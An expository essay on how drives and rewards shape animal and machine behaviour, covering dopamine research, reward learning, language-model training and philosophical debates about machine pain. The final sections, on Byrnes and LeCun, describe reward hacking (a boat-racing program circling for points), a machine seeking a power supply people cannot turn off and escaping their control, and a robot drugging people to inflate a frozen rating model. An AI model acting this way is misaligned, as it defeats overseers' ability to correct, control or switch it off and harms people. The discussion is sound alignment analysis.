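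Brain recordings also suggest that an animal's reward signals depend on its current needs. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* reports that a salty taste reduced the activity of dopamine neurons in rats with normal sodium levels, but in rats short of sodium it produced larger peaks than sugar did. In Robke, Arbab and colleagues' *Value-Driven Adaptations of Mesolimbic Dopamine Release* (2024), rats learned that a signal meant food was coming. After they had eaten their fill, the signal triggered less dopamine release, even though they had not experienced the signal with food since then. Some of these effects need only a small change to an ordinary learner. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* adds a drive function to model how the taste of salt and the need for it interact.

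### Acting without earning anything

The salt experiment is weaker evidence that the rats were flexible about how to get salt, because the metal lever wasn't salty and pressing it had never produced salt. Robinson and Berridge report that in earlier experiments, rats newly short of salt often didn't work for it until they had tasted it again. This fits Balleine and Dickinson's finding that a hungry animal may have to learn what a food is worth before it works harder for that food. In some older studies, though, a salt shortage did make rats press a lever they associated with salt.

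The rats clearly wanted to get at the lever, but nibbling it earned them nothing. Dayan and Berridge think similar responses would probably have continued even if the rats had lost some of the sugar by making them. Such behavior is hard to explain if all motivation serves a reward. Perhaps some motives arise in certain circumstances and push the animal to act, whether or not the action brings any reward.

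Saying that approaching the lever must have been rewarding in itself explains nothing unless there is some independent sign of the reward. Without one, a defender of reward could say the same about whatever the rats did. Giving the moth a point for flying towards the light has the same problem.

Approaching something that reliably comes before food usually helps an animal in the wild, because that thing is often near the food or part of it. Dayan and Berridge point out that an inherited response saves the animal from searching through a huge number of possible actions, although it can be the wrong one in a particular case. The motive then serves fitness without serving any reward that the animal receives, whereas the kitchen robot takes the cloth only because of the reward it expects. A drive can therefore combine a flexible judgement of what is worth having with a fairly rigid way of pursuing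 it.

### One signal or several?

The kitchen robot's reward is a single number at each step, whether it has scorched its gripper or saved the soup. Animals' reward signals may keep more information about what happened. Millidge and colleagues reanalysed recordings from 19 dopamine neurons in one monkey that had learned which pictures came before juice and which before banana. All of the neurons were more active when the picture signalled a food the monkey valued more, but in seven of them the effect was significantly stronger for one of the two foods. In 1,000 random shuffles of the juice and banana labels, there were never as many as seven such neurons.

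Results from one monkey can't settle the question, and most of the neurons seemed to carry a mixture of the two signals. The evidence is clearer in fruit flies, which have different dopamine neurons for sugar, water, courtship and unpleasant events. These neurons connect to largely separate compartments in the brain.

Separate values help an agent when its needs change. If its needs never change, a single total works just as well, because the weighted sum always comes to the same number. Millidge and colleagues simulated learners in a room of 36 squares containing three objects. Only one object was worth reaching at any time, and which one it was changed from time to time. A learner with a single value for each square had to relearn its values after each change, while one with a separate value for each object in each square adapted quickly. The second learner stored only 108 numbers, compared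 with 1,296 for a rival method that records how often each square leads to each of the others.

*Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* takes the separation further by giving each of an agent's needs its own small learner. In simulations where agents had to keep several bodily quantities stable in a changing environment, these collections of learners satisfied the agent's needs much better overall than a single learner did.

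Giving each drive its own learner can also cause mistakes. Suppose an animal is equally hungry and thirsty and comes to a junction. The left path leads to 10 units of food and the right path to 10 units of water. The middle path leads to a second junction, where the animal can get either 9 units of food or 9 units of water, but not both. The food learner gives the middle path a value of 9 because it assumes the animal will choose food at the second junction. The water learner also gives it 9, assuming the animal will choose water. Added together, these values give the middle path 18, compared with 10 for each of the others, so the animal takes it and gets only 9 units.

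The mistake disappears if each learner predicts what the whole animal will do next. If the animal always chooses food at the second junction, the learner for water should give the middle path a value of 0, and the total falls to 9. The separate values in *Reward Bases* work this way because each one learns from what actually happens next.

Moerland and colleagues surveyed 52 papers on emotion in learning machines and found that designers have long used bodily needs to make agents switch between goals. Needs can also replace detailed instructions. Engineers often teach a simulated body to walk by rewarding it for moving forward. Yoshida and colleagues describe simulations in which agents learned to move their whole bodies as a side effect of regulating their internal state, because they had to move to reach food. This is close to what we would expect from the case for built-in goals, since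 the reward concerned the body's condition and the agents had to find the movements themselves. The researchers present real robots as a potential application.

### Stopping what the agent is doing

Pain can interrupt a person running for a bus. An artificial agent that chooses a new action at every step doesn't need such an interruption, because it can change course as soon as its sensors register a problem. Interruption matters more for agents that commit to a long plan or check only some of their sensors while carrying it out.

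Rats can stop working for food in situations where a reward-maximising agent would continue. A signal that an electric shock is coming can make a rat freeze. Suppose the shock is unavoidable and worth −10, and the rat has time to earn three food pellets worth 1 each before it arrives. The rat's total is −7 if it keeps working and −10 if it freezes, so an agent that had learned these values would collect the pellets.

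Freezing makes more sense outside the laboratory, where it may keep a predator from noticing the animal. As with nibbling the lever, the animal responds in a way that usually helps, even in a situation where it doesn't. An engineer could make a machine behave like this by adding a rule that stops its arm whenever something touches it. The rule would override the policy with a fixed response that the reward function alone did not provide.

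### What happens to the reward after training?

A reward may be used only briefly, as it is with language models, the systems behind chatbots. Developers first train a model to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a huge amount of text. Many then use reinforcement learning to make its answers more useful. In this step, the policy is how the model chooses the next word given the text so far, and the reward is a score for the answer.

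The score can come from several sources. In one common method, people compare pairs of answers and say which they prefer. Developers use these judgements to train a second model that predicts which answers people will like, and its predictions become the reward. For mathematics or programming, a program can often check the answer.

Suppose the model tries the same sum eight times and gets it right twice. Right answers score 1 and wrong ones 0, so the average is 0.25. One widely used method compares each attempt with this average. The two right answers are 0.75 above it, so training changes the model's connections to make the words in those answers more likely. The six wrong answers are 0.25 below it, so their words become less likely, but by a smaller amount each. Over many such problems, the model gets better at sums.

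Developers normally stop changing the model's connections when they release it, and no program scores its answers to users to train it during use. If someone corrects a mistake, the model can use the correction for the rest of the conversation, because it is part of the text the model works from. The next conversation starts without the correction unless the product saves notes. Developers may collect users' reactions and train a later version on them. This is more like the slow outer level of feedback in Gwern's two-level picture than like an animal learning from a burn.

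Hunger is very different in this respect. If the developers reversed the reward after release, so that wrong answers scored 1, the model would still give right ones, because the reward no longer affects it. But when the injections reversed the value of salt, the rats changed their behaviour immediately, because they used value to choose what to do as well as to learn.

An agent can still respond to its needs after training ends. Suppose a robot has learned to go to a charger in the hall when its battery is low, and its designer then stops all further learning. The robot still goes to the hall when its battery runs low, because the battery level is part of the state it acts on. If someone moves the charger to the kitchen, the robot can no longer learn from its failed trips, so it may keep going to the hall until its battery is empty, unless it learned during training to search for chargers.

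The computational neuroscientist Gaurav Suri argues in *To function in the real world, AI needs motivation* that today's systems can carry out actions but don't really regulate them to suit the circumstances. He points to the worm *C. elegans*, which has only 302 neurons but is more willing to cross an unpleasant barrier to reach food when it is hungry. This is good reason to think that behaviour can depend on a need without a complicated brain. It also suggests that most chatbots lack such behaviour because nobody has given them a need to regulate, rather than because it is technically difficult. A robot vacuum cleaner returns to its dock when its battery is low, but this is usually a fixed response to a need, written as a rule by a programmer.

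Designers could also leave the reward switched on after release. A bodily reward suits this because a robot can measure its own charge, temperature and damage for as long as it runs, whereas a reward based on people's preferences needs people, or a model of them, to judge each new action. A chatbot has no obvious equivalent of a low battery, but a system that writes software could keep learning from whether its programs work.

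### A drive can't do the learning

To stay adaptable, an agent must keep learning, not just keep receiving reward, but new learning can damage old knowledge. A neural network stores what it has learned in connections that many tasks share. When a robot learns to look for its charger in the kitchen, the changes to these connections can damage what it knew about the stairs. Making the changes smaller helps protect the old knowledge but slows new learning.

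Researchers call this the trade-off between plasticity and stability. *An Arbitration Control for an Ensemble of Diversified DQN variants* (2025) describes groups of learners as a promising remedy. Such a group keeps several policies or sets of values and uses whichever suits the situation, so new learning need not overwrite everything at once. One method trains several sets of values on different samples of the agent's experience. This resembles having a separate learner for each need, but the purpose is different, since an agent with only one need could still use several learners to remember how to meet it in different places.

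Drives can limit what an animal learns. Millidge and colleagues cite a study in which fish that became familiar with a stimulus while hungry later chose it over an equally palatable alternative much more often than fish that became familiar with it while full. In another study, animals were trained with a signal that came before food. Their dopamine neurons later responded to the signal only if the animals had been hungry during training. In animals that had been full, the neurons responded only to the food itself, as though the animals had learned nothing about the signal.

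To reproduce this, the researchers multiplied each prediction error by the strength of the matching need. An error of 4 counts as 4 when the need is 1, but as 1 when the need is 0.25, so the animal learns a quarter as much from the same meal. Such an animal learns most about what it needs now, but when it gets hungry again, it may not remember where the food was.

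## Does a drive have to be felt to do its work?

The kitchen robot learned to use a cloth from a reward of −10 for scorching its gripper, and we can explain that learning without assuming it felt pain. People also learn to use a cloth, but the burn hurts them. If a robot can learn without feeling pain, it is unclear what feeling pain adds in people or why evolution produced it.

Kolodny, Moyal and Edelman (2021), in *A possible evolutionary function of phenomenal conscious experience of pain*, give the example of a self-driving car whose reward function gives danger a low score. The scores directly determine what the car does, so it can avoid danger without feeling anything. Animals' need for motivation is therefore not enough to explain why pain hurts, since a low score has the same effect on the car.

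Other familiar explanations have the same problem. A reflex usually gets the hand off the stove before the burn starts to hurt. Avoiding the stove afterwards requires only a low stored value, and credit assignment is arithmetic. Kolodny and colleagues also discuss a theory that regret evolved to make people respect the norms of their group. They ask why regret has to be painful, when people could make a mental note not to repeat the act.

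*Towards a neuroethological approach to consciousness* describes epiphenomenalism, the view that consciousness is a by-product of brain activity and has no effects. If this were true, an animal that found burns delightful would still avoid them, so it would be a strange coincidence that injuries feel bad and food feels good.

### Pain as the price of a bid

Kolodny and colleagues base their own answer on the biology of signalling. When a bird returns to its nest with food, it can't tell directly how hungry each chick is. If begging took no effort, every chick would beg as loudly as possible and the parent would learn nothing from the noise. Because begging uses energy, it is more worthwhile for a hungry chick than for a full one, so loud begging is a fairly reliable sign of hunger. A peacock's tail may be a similar sign of health, since only a healthy bird can cope with such a handicap.

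They suggest that something like this happens inside a brain. Suppose someone is reaching into a bramble bush for blackberries and the thorns are scratching their arm. One plan is to keep reaching and another is to pull back. In the theory, a separate process, called an actor, promotes each plan, and the actors bid for control of the body.

Each actor has a credit balance that limits how confident it can be. To get control, it has to give up some credit in advance, and the amount is the same for every actor. It then gains or loses credit depending on how the plan turned out. An actor that keeps bidding for bad plans will run out of credit.

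Suppose, for illustration, that each actor starts with 10 points, uses 4 to make a bid, and receives 6 if its plan succeeds and none if it fails. A plan that works three times in four gains half a point per attempt on average, while a plan that works one time in four loses 2.5. An actor that fails on its first two attempts has 2 points left, too few to bid again. This happens about 6% of the time with the good plan and 56% with the bad one.

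On this theory, pain is the spending of credit, and more intense pain means more credit is spent. Pleasant feelings restore credit to the actors responsible for them. Someone carrying a very hot pot can still get it back to the stove, but only if the plan to hold on has enough credit to outbid the plan to drop it. The theory also gives a reason why people can't turn pain off at will, because a charge that bidders could cancel wouldn't keep their bids honest.

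Kolodny and colleagues think the actors may be loops of neurons that connect the cortex with the basal ganglia, structures deep in the brain that help select actions. These loops compete, and when one action wins, the brain actively inhibits the others. If the theory is right, the loops should carry a signal of bidding strength, distinct from prediction errors, that pain reduces and pleasure restores. A learning program with penalties of this kind should also do better than an ordinary one. These predictions are useful, but the researchers report no tests of them.

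The comparison with chicks is imperfect because a chick has information about its hunger that its parent lacks, whereas one brain contains both the plans and the records of how well they have worked. The brain could just choose the plan with the best record. Kolodny and colleagues reply that the plans compete even though they share a body, and that costly signals can prevent honest mistakes as well as cheating. That is possible, but an engineer would probably try choosing by record first because it is simpler.

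A more serious problem is that the point system above worked without hurting anyone. Kolodny and colleagues cite theories on which feeling is a certain pattern of activity in a system, but they don't claim to prove that the penalty has to be felt. They also admit that felt pain isn't necessarily more effective than a direct connection that suppresses bad plans. Evolution may have happened to produce a system that hurts and then been unable to replace it, much as a bird species can get stuck with wasteful begging.

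### Signals that became goals

In *The value of consciousness*, Moncoucy, Dołęga and colleagues (2025) think feelings evolved as a rough substitute for fitness because no animal can observe its own fitness. The unpleasantness of hunger signals that an animal's condition is bad and pushes it to find food.

Such signals also make it easier to compare very different things. For example, rats will put up with cold to get tastier food, which requires weighing temperature against taste. *Consciousness at sea* describes related theories in which valence is a common currency for choosing between actions. Lacalli (2024), in *The function(s) of consciousness*, suggests that consciousness first evolved to make the control of motivation depend more on each animal's past experience.

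An unfelt reward could do all of this, and Moncoucy and colleagues concede that unconscious systems could in principle send the same signals. But they think that once animals had feelings, the feelings became goals in themselves. Sweetness led our ancestors to energy-rich food when food was scarce. People now eat sweets because they enjoy the taste, even when the sugar harms them, and some bungee jump for the thrill. Moncoucy and colleagues compare this with Goodhart's law in economics, which says that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

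This is a good description of human behaviour, but it doesn't show that the behaviour requires feeling. A simulated animal rewarded for sweetness would also eat too much in a world full of sugar, and we could explain this without assuming that it enjoyed the taste. Moncoucy and colleagues could answer that people aim at the experience itself. Someone who buys an ice cream wants the taste they remember, and probably isn't thinking about the receptors in their brain. This is a reason to think that feelings affect what people choose, but not that every adaptable agent needs them.

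Moncoucy and colleagues also cite experiments by Skora and others in which people could learn which action brought a reward only if they were consciously aware of the shape that signalled it. This is some evidence that human learning depends on consciousness. But awareness of a shape is different from feeling pleasure or pain, and the kitchen robot learned the same kind of thing from a few sums. Perhaps evolution made human learning depend on consciousness even though another design would have worked. Moncoucy and colleagues roughly agree, since they think an unconscious version would have needed a different evolutionary history.

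### Does a planner need something to care about?

A more ambitious argument starts from people's ability to plan. A planner that asks why it should hunt can answer that its body needs food and will die without it, but it can still ask why dying matters. Because planning can only find ways to get a result, and can't show that any result is worth getting, the chain of reasons has to end in something that matters to the planner for no further reason.

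According to this argument, neutral information can't end the chain. A reading of "water reserves 3%" wouldn't make anyone drink unless they already cared about running out of water. Anger wouldn't make anyone act either if it were only a red tint over everything they saw. Evolution couldn't give the planner a running measure of its fitness, so it produced signals such as thirst and pain, which the planner can't reason away, and linked them to a model of a self that the planner treats as "me". On this view, to feel is to have such signals.

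The first part is convincing, and it matches Batali and Grundy's argument that at least one evaluation has to be inborn. But a chain of reasons can end in a mechanism instead of a feeling. The kitchen robot is built to choose the action with the highest value, so it avoids a reward of −10 without having a reason to. Likewise, a reading of 3% can make an agent look for water if a formula like Keramati and Gutkin's turns the reading into a drive. That formula also puts several needs on one scale, so the agent doesn't need feelings to choose between them.

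Unlike the robot, people can question their goals. A person on hunger strike can decide not to eat, but the hunger still affects them. The planner therefore needs signals that keep their influence whatever it concludes, which is close to Gwern's view of pain. But an engineer could also make a signal permanent, and whether it hurt would still be an open question.

People with akinetic mutism, a rare condition, are awake and can often understand speech, but they hardly move or speak and seem indifferent to pain, thirst and hunger. One patient who recovered said that she had followed conversations but that nothing had "mattered". This suggests that people stop acting when nothing matters to them. But the patients seem to lose both the feelings and the influence those feelings normally have on their choices, so the condition, like pain asymbolia, doesn't show which of the two is necessary.

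The argument gives a good reason for a planner to have built-in goals that it can't discard. It supports a conclusion about feeling only if we also assume that feeling consists in having such goals and a model of oneself. That assumption is a form of functionalism and needs its own defence.

### Mad pain, Martian pain and a billion people with radios

Lewis imagined two cases to test theories of pain. One is a madman whose pain makes him think about mathematics and snap his fingers, and who has no wish for it to stop. The other is a Martian who reacts to injury as humans do but has completely different insides. Lewis wanted a theory on which both could be in pain. *David Lewis, Anesthesia by Genocide* (Schwitzgebel, 2011) explains that a simple identity theory excludes the Martian. A simple functionalism has trouble with the madman, because his state doesn't have the usual effects of pain.

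Lewis's solution was to classify a state by what it normally does in a population. The madman is in pain because he is in the state that plays the role of pain in other humans, and the Martian is in pain because he is in the state that plays that role in Martians. A drive can therefore exist in an individual without doing its usual work, as long as it does that work in others of the same kind.

If the madman's pain depends on what is normal in his population, killing enough of the other people might stop his pain without changing him, an odd consequence that the title of Schwitzgebel's post hints at. The theory is also hard to apply to machines. The relevant population for a chatbot might be its own copies, all chatbots, or the people whose writing it learned from, and a robot that is the only one of its kind may have no suitable population.

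Block's objection concerns the opposite case, in which something plays the whole role of pain but nobody feels anything. In *The China Brain*, Block (1978) asks us to imagine a human-looking body with a hollow head full of tiny men. Lights show what the senses detect, buttons move the muscles, and a card on the wall shows the system's current state. One man's only job is to press button 191 and replace the card with an M when the card shows a G and light 17 goes on. The others have equally simple jobs, and together the men reproduce the functional organisation of a particular person.

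In another version, Block replaces the little men with a billion people in China, who use two-way radios to control the body for an hour. If someone stepped on its foot, the body would presumably wince and complain. Block finds it absurd to think that the whole system would feel pain, apart from anything the people with the radios felt. Philosophers call the felt qualities of experience qualia, so this is known as the absent qualia argument.

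The system's slowness doesn't matter much, since there could be intelligent creatures we could understand only by speeding up films of them. A better reply is that brains don't look like obvious places for feelings either. Block answers that we know from our own case that brains can produce feelings, but we have no such evidence about a crowd with radios. The system's winces aren't good evidence, since it winces only because someone designed it to imitate a person.

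Lewis holds that a system that is in pain feels it. In the *Postscript to "Mad Pain and Martian Pain"*, Lewis (1983) also considers someone who has never tasted Vegemite, a salty yeast spread, and who could learn every scientific fact about it without knowing what it tastes like. Similarly, a surgeon born without the ability to feel pain could know everything about nerves but not what a burn feels like. These cases seem to show that functional descriptions leave something out.

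Lewis replies that the surgeon lacks an ability, not a piece of information. People who know what a burn feels like can recognise the feeling, imagine it, and predict how they would react to another one. He compares them with a device that stores facts and makes templates of patterns it has been shown. If someone describes a new pattern to the device, it has the information but no template, so it can't recognise the pattern in the usual way, even though the description leaves out nothing supernatural.

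This explains well why reading about pain is no substitute for having it. But it doesn't answer Block's objection. The billion people could also give their artificial body the ability to recognise the state and talk about it, and Block would still doubt that the body felt anything.

In *Why You Can't Make a Computer That Feels Pain*, Dennett (1978) sets out to design a robot that feels pain, to see where the sceptic's objections come from. He concludes that the problem is the ordinary concept of pain. People's beliefs about pain contradict each other, so no robot could satisfy them all. For example, most people think that pain is unpleasant by definition, yet they also believe the lobotomy patients who said they no longer minded their pain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes another tension. People say that a pain is in their thigh, but they don't accept that it is the same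 thing as any physical condition of the thigh.

If Dennett is right, failing to build a machine that meets every condition wouldn't show that machines can't suffer, because humans don't meet every condition either. People would have to improve the concept before applying it to a robot. His argument is more persuasive about borderline cases than about ordinary ones, since nobody needs a better definition to know that a burnt hand hurts.

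### Replacing a brain one neuron at a time

Shoemaker's *Absent Qualia Are Impossible* argues against Block that functional organisation like ours can't exist without feelings. Chalmers (1995) defends a weaker claim in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*. He accepts that a being with human functional organisation and no feelings may be logically possible, which would refute the view that feelings are identical to functional states. But he thinks such beings can't exist in the actual world, because the right organisation always brings feeling with it, as a law of nature.

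In his thought experiment, surgeons replace a man's neurons one by one with silicon chips. Each chip responds to its neighbours exactly as the old neuron did, so the man's behaviour never changes. If he starts with a throbbing headache and the all-silicon version of him would feel nothing, the headache must either vanish suddenly or fade gradually along the way.

If the headache vanished suddenly, replacing one particular neuron would turn the whole headache off. Surgeons could then turn the pain on and off by swapping that neuron and its chip, which would be unlike any other law of nature we know. If the headache faded, the man would at some stage feel only a mild twinge but still sincerely complain of a throbbing headache. He would be rational, conscious and completely wrong about his own experience. Chalmers finds both options so implausible that he thinks the silicon version probably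 has the headache too.

The argument is strong, but it isn't a proof. The surgery guarantees that the man will say the same things whatever happens to his feelings, so his judgements may be less reliable than usual.

Mandik's *Robot Pain* compares this kind of argument with one adapted from the philosopher John Searle. Suppose Searle takes painkillers so that he feels nothing, then memorises a program for behaving as if he were in pain. He watches people poke him and follows the program so well that everyone is convinced he is in pain. The conclusion is that a robot could also run the program without pain, since Searle can.

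The argument assumes that someone who doesn't seem to himself to be in pain isn't in pain. The neuron argument, as Mandik presents it, assumes the reverse, that someone who seems to himself to be in pain is in pain. The second assumption looks safer. It is hard to make sense of an agony that someone only seems to feel, but a person absorbed in a film may notice a headache only at the end and think they have had it for an hour.

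Even if the neuron argument works, it applies only to machines that copy a brain's organisation in great detail. It gives no reason to think that the kitchen robot or a language model feels anything.

### What would count as pain in a machine?

A reward doesn't count as pain just because it is negative, since adding a constant to every reward can sometimes remove the minus sign without changing what the agent does. The kitchen robot's −10 also does far less than pain does in people, because it only corrects one stored number.

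Functionalists can't be too quick to deny that the robot feels anything, though, because it has simple versions of everything on Putnam's list: damage sensors, a ranking of outcomes and some way of learning. A functionalist who thinks it feels nothing has to say what else is required. Moncoucy and colleagues suggest that an agent must also be sensitive to its own sensations and care about them, so they doubt that simple learning agents or large language models are conscious. But nobody has shown how complex the functional role has to be.

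Before saying that a machine was in pain, a functionalist would want to find a single internal state that did most of the following:

- It arises when something damages or threatens the machine, and not merely when the machine processes words about damage.
- It competes with other goals, and can interrupt a plan when it is strong enough.
- It makes the machine protect the damaged part and avoid the cause later, including in ways its designers did not train.
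- It leads the machine to judge that something is wrong with it, for reasons other than that people say such things.

Language models are especially hard to test because they learn from human writing. One possible test resembles the experiment in which rats had to choose between getting tasty food and avoiding the cold. A model could play a game in which it is warned that the highest-scoring option will cause pain. If the model gave up more points as the described pain became worse, its choices would look like an animal's trade-off.

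But the model has read countless accounts of people avoiding pain, so it might make the same choices just by predicting what a person would do. This is Block's point about the winces. The test also only describes pain, without injuring the model or causing any other harm it could detect. Reading the words "you are in agony" doesn't hurt a person either.

Researchers could partly check for imitation by asking the model to choose for an invented character. If it made the same trade-offs for the character as for itself, its choices would more likely reflect knowledge about pain than pain of its own. A model that never gave up points would be hard to interpret too, because its training might have taught it to pursue high scores or to deny having feelings.

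Looking inside the model for a state that plays pain's role, and then changing that state directly, would be more informative. If weakening it made the model protect itself less, interrupt its work less and complain less, all together, the case for a functional equivalent of pain would be much stronger. Block could still doubt that the model felt anything, but a functionalist would have good reason to take the possibility seriously.

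One way to test Kolodny and colleagues' theory is to build a learning program that incurs pain-like costs and see whether it does better than a program without them. But if pain consists in incurring such a cost, the experiment might cause suffering, and they say it is an open question whether anyone could run it without doing so.

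## Do built-in drives keep a learner aimed at what its designer wanted?

Diet cola satisfies a wish for something sweet but supplies almost no energy, and contraception lets people have sex without having children. Both give people the pleasure without the energy or offspring it led to in their ancestors' time. People could invent them because drives don't fix how they are satisfied. This flexibility lets an animal learn to eat an unfamiliar fruit, and it also lets a clever enough animal invent a sweetener.

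Fixed responses also go wrong, as when a moth circles a lamp, but this happens to the moth only when someone has put a lamp nearby. A learner can search for easier ways to satisfy its drives, and the more it tries, the more it will find. Suppose one new food in a hundred tastes very sweet but has no nutritional value. An animal that tries five new foods has about a 5% chance of finding one of these, while an animal that tries 200 has about an 87% chance.

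Diet cola satisfies a drinker's taste for sweetness without providing the sugar that the taste evolved to detect. This is no failure for the drinker, who wanted sweetness without sugar, and evolution has no intentions to frustrate. But an engineer would count it as a failure if a machine satisfied its drives without doing what they were meant to make it do. Chen and Macosko (2026), in *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, compare people who eat refined sugar with programs that "hack" their reward by scoring highly in a way the designer didn't intend. Their example is a program trained on a boat-racing game, which learned to go round in circles collecting power-ups because that scored more than racing.

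They think a powerful learner with a badly chosen reward will inevitably do this. That seems too strong for animals, because several drives often serve the same need and respond to different signs of it. A rat that lived on saccharin would still get hungry. Imperfect drives can make up for each other's flaws as long as the same trick doesn't satisfy them all.

### A part that learns and a part that steers

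Steven Byrnes, a physicist who became an AI safety researcher, has a theory of how drives guide a learning brain. According to Asterisk magazine, he divides the brain into two parts. One part learns, and it includes the cortex, hippocampus, cerebellum and striatum. It builds a model of the world and makes plans, but at birth it produces almost nothing useful. Byrnes thinks it makes up more than 90% of the human brain.

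The steering part, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is mostly hardwired. It runs fixed responses such as vomiting, and it supplies the rewards that train the learning part. The learning parts of squirrels and people have much the same structure, but squirrels learn to bury nuts and people learn to deceive each other because their steering parts reward different things.

The steering part also does its own sensory processing. The superior colliculus, a region of the midbrain, can detect faces, movement and threats before the cortex has finished processing the scene. A dark shape that grows overhead, as a diving bird would, is enough to make a mouse run.

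Chen and Macosko find support for this division in recent maps of the mouse brain. The cortex and cerebellum contain the most neurons, but the hypothalamus, brainstem and nearby regions contain the most types of neuron. They suggest that a learning system can grow by repeating the same circuit, whereas each inherited behaviour needs its own circuits. Swallowing, for example, requires dozens of muscles to contract in order and in time with breathing.

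The maps fit Byrnes's theory, but they aren't an independent test of it, since Chen and Macosko credit him with the idea. Their paper also hasn't been peer reviewed yet. The variety of cells would also make sense if these regions only controlled reflexes and regulated the body, and it doesn't show that the cortex starts out blank. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, Byrnes acknowledges that most evolutionary psychologists disagree with him about this and think the cortex inherits specialised modules. Midler and Vazquez's evolved networks also suggest that selection can shape a learner's starting point as well as its rewards.

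### Pointing a drive at something not yet learned

Taste receptors detect sugar and nerve endings detect injury, so a hardwired circuit can reward one and punish the other. No receptor detects debt or a colleague's respect. The learning part of the brain forms these concepts during life, in neurons that the genes can't identify in advance, and some people never form them. Yet a scientist who makes a mistake in front of someone they admire will probably feel ashamed. Byrnes has to explain how an inherited drive can respond to such a situation.

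He thinks the brain does it with learned predictors, which he calls Thought Assessors. Each one learns to predict one signal from the steering part, such as the signal for a sweet taste or for tears. It starts with connections from many neurons in the learning part and strengthens the ones that help it predict.

Suppose a predictor of sweetness has connections from the concepts "cake" and "plate", both with a strength of zero. It predicts sweetness by adding the strengths of the connections from active concepts. After each occasion, it adds half the error (actual sweetness minus predicted sweetness) to each of those strengths.

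| Occasion | Prediction | Actual sweetness | Strength of "cake" | Strength of "plate" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cake on a plate | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Empty plate | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Cake on a plate | 0.75 | 1 | 0.63 | 0.38 |
| Empty plate | 0.38 | 0 | 0.63 | 0.19 |

With more experience, "cake" approaches 1 and "plate" approaches 0. Thinking about the cake in the kitchen is then enough to predict sweetness. The steering part combines this prediction with many others, perhaps hundreds or thousands, and with the state of the body. The thought persists and leads to action if the result is good, but another thought replaces it if the result is bad.

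Byrnes uses this to explain why rats approached the salt lever the first time they were short of salt. In this account, one predictor signalled that the lever was bad, but another predicted the taste of salt. The steering part, which also receives signals about the body's sodium, could override the first predictor. Millidge and colleagues' method of storing separate values is similar.

Laughter is one of the theory's best-developed social examples. Many biologists think it evolved to signal that a fight is only play. Byrnes proposes that the steering part triggers laughter when it detects slight danger in an otherwise safe situation, as when someone tickles a baby. A predictor learns which situations go with this trigger, and over the years these come to include jokes and awkward conversations.

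Songbirds provide some evidence that brains can compute rewards from learned material. A young bird memorises an older bird's song and practises it thousands of times. Its dopamine neurons respond according to whether each note comes closer to the remembered song than expected. When the bird sings to a potential mate, its brain suppresses these error signals. The bird seems to inherit the goal of matching an older bird's song, but it has to learn which song to match. However, Asterisk describes the details of Byrnes's theory as far from validated, and nobody has identified the predictor for something like shame.

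The cake example also shows why predictors don't solve an engineer's problem. If the learner never sees an empty plate, the strengths for the plate and the cake both stay at 0.5 after the first slice. Its predictions are perfect while the plate holds cake, but they depend equally on the plate and the cake, so they will be wrong when the plate holds fish.

Byrnes describes a method, which he calls "lousy", for aiming a machine at human flourishing. People would watch many videos and label the moments that show flourishing. A predictor would learn to recognise those moments, and the machine would get a reward whenever its thoughts activated the predictor. But if people in the videos usually smile when they are flourishing, the predictor may respond mainly to smiles.

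### Which drives does a capable learner need?

Byrnes thinks curiosity may be necessary for a machine to become generally intelligent, because a machine that knows nothing can't work out why new information would be useful and may need a drive to explore until it can. Once it knows a lot, it can work out that new information will help it design a better solar cell, for example, so it has a reason to explore without being curious. The simulation of birds looking for worms supports part of this argument, since a reward for doing something different helped only birds that couldn't plan all the way to a worm.

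He suspects that curiosity alone would be too undirected, because a machine might endlessly find new patterns in the shapes of clouds and ignore people completely. The human brainstem directs attention to faces, and he guesses that it does the same for speech. A machine might need something similar, at least early on.

Byrnes doesn't include kindness among the drives that intelligence requires. Some people seem to lack the usual drives behind guilt and sympathy but still understand the world well, including other people's feelings. He concludes that a machine could be highly capable without caring about anyone. Its programmers could give it human social drives if they knew how these worked, or they could reward it for something no animal has a built-in drive for, such as increasing a company's bank balance.

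He also argues that such motives don't appear by themselves. A program learning to play games that always receives zero reward will keep making random moves, and it won't start to fight for justice. Like Batali and Grundy's argument for an inborn evaluation, this argument is convincing but doesn't show how many separate social drives people inherit.

### LeCun's hard-wired discomfort

The computer scientist Yann LeCun has proposed a design for intelligent machines that depends on built-in drives. An "intrinsic cost" module computes a single number for the machine's discomfort. Injury and a low battery raise the number, while new experiences lower it. LeCun suggests that being with people, receiving praise or seeing someone happy could lower it too, and that seeing someone in pain could raise it. The machine plans its actions to keep discomfort low over the long run. It can't alter the module,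 and LeCun thinks this will keep its behaviour from drifting.

In *LeCun’s “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes (2023) argues that several of these drives would set the machine against the people in charge of it. If low charge is uncomfortable and people might not recharge the machine, it has a reason to find a power supply they can't turn off. If people might damage it or give it nothing interesting to do, it has similar reasons to escape their control. AI safety researchers call this instrumental convergence, because machines with very different goals would all benefit from staying switched on and having more power and resources.

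The machine in Byrnes's example only wants a full battery, so the example holds even if, as LeCun has argued elsewhere, intelligence alone doesn't produce a desire to dominate. Leaving out hunger, pain and curiosity wouldn't remove a machine's reason to resist being switched off, since a machine that wants to design a better solar cell is also more likely to succeed if nobody can stop it.

In his revised introduction to the subject, Byrnes says that instrumental convergence arises when a machine cares about the future state of the world, especially weeks, months or longer from now, because it then has time to benefit from gaining control. He therefore doesn't consider it inevitable. A machine without such concerns would be safer, but he expects it to achieve little and to lose out to machines from less cautious companies.

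Byrnes also doubts that the kindness drives would work. LeCun describes them in only a few phrases, so Byrnes had to guess how an engineer would build them. In his version, people watch video from the robot's cameras and rate it from 1 to 10 for things such as whether someone nearby is happy or is praising the robot. Engineers train a model to predict the ratings, then freeze it and put it in the module.

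The robot could then get excellent scores by strapping people to beds and giving them heroin, as long as they kept thanking it. It might also discover that films with certain strange textures cause the rating model to give even higher scores by mistake. The model will sometimes give wrong ratings to scenes unlike any that people labelled, and the robot will sometimes mispredict how the model would rate plans that nobody has tried. Because the robot is looking for high scores, it will tend to find the cases where these errors make the score too high.

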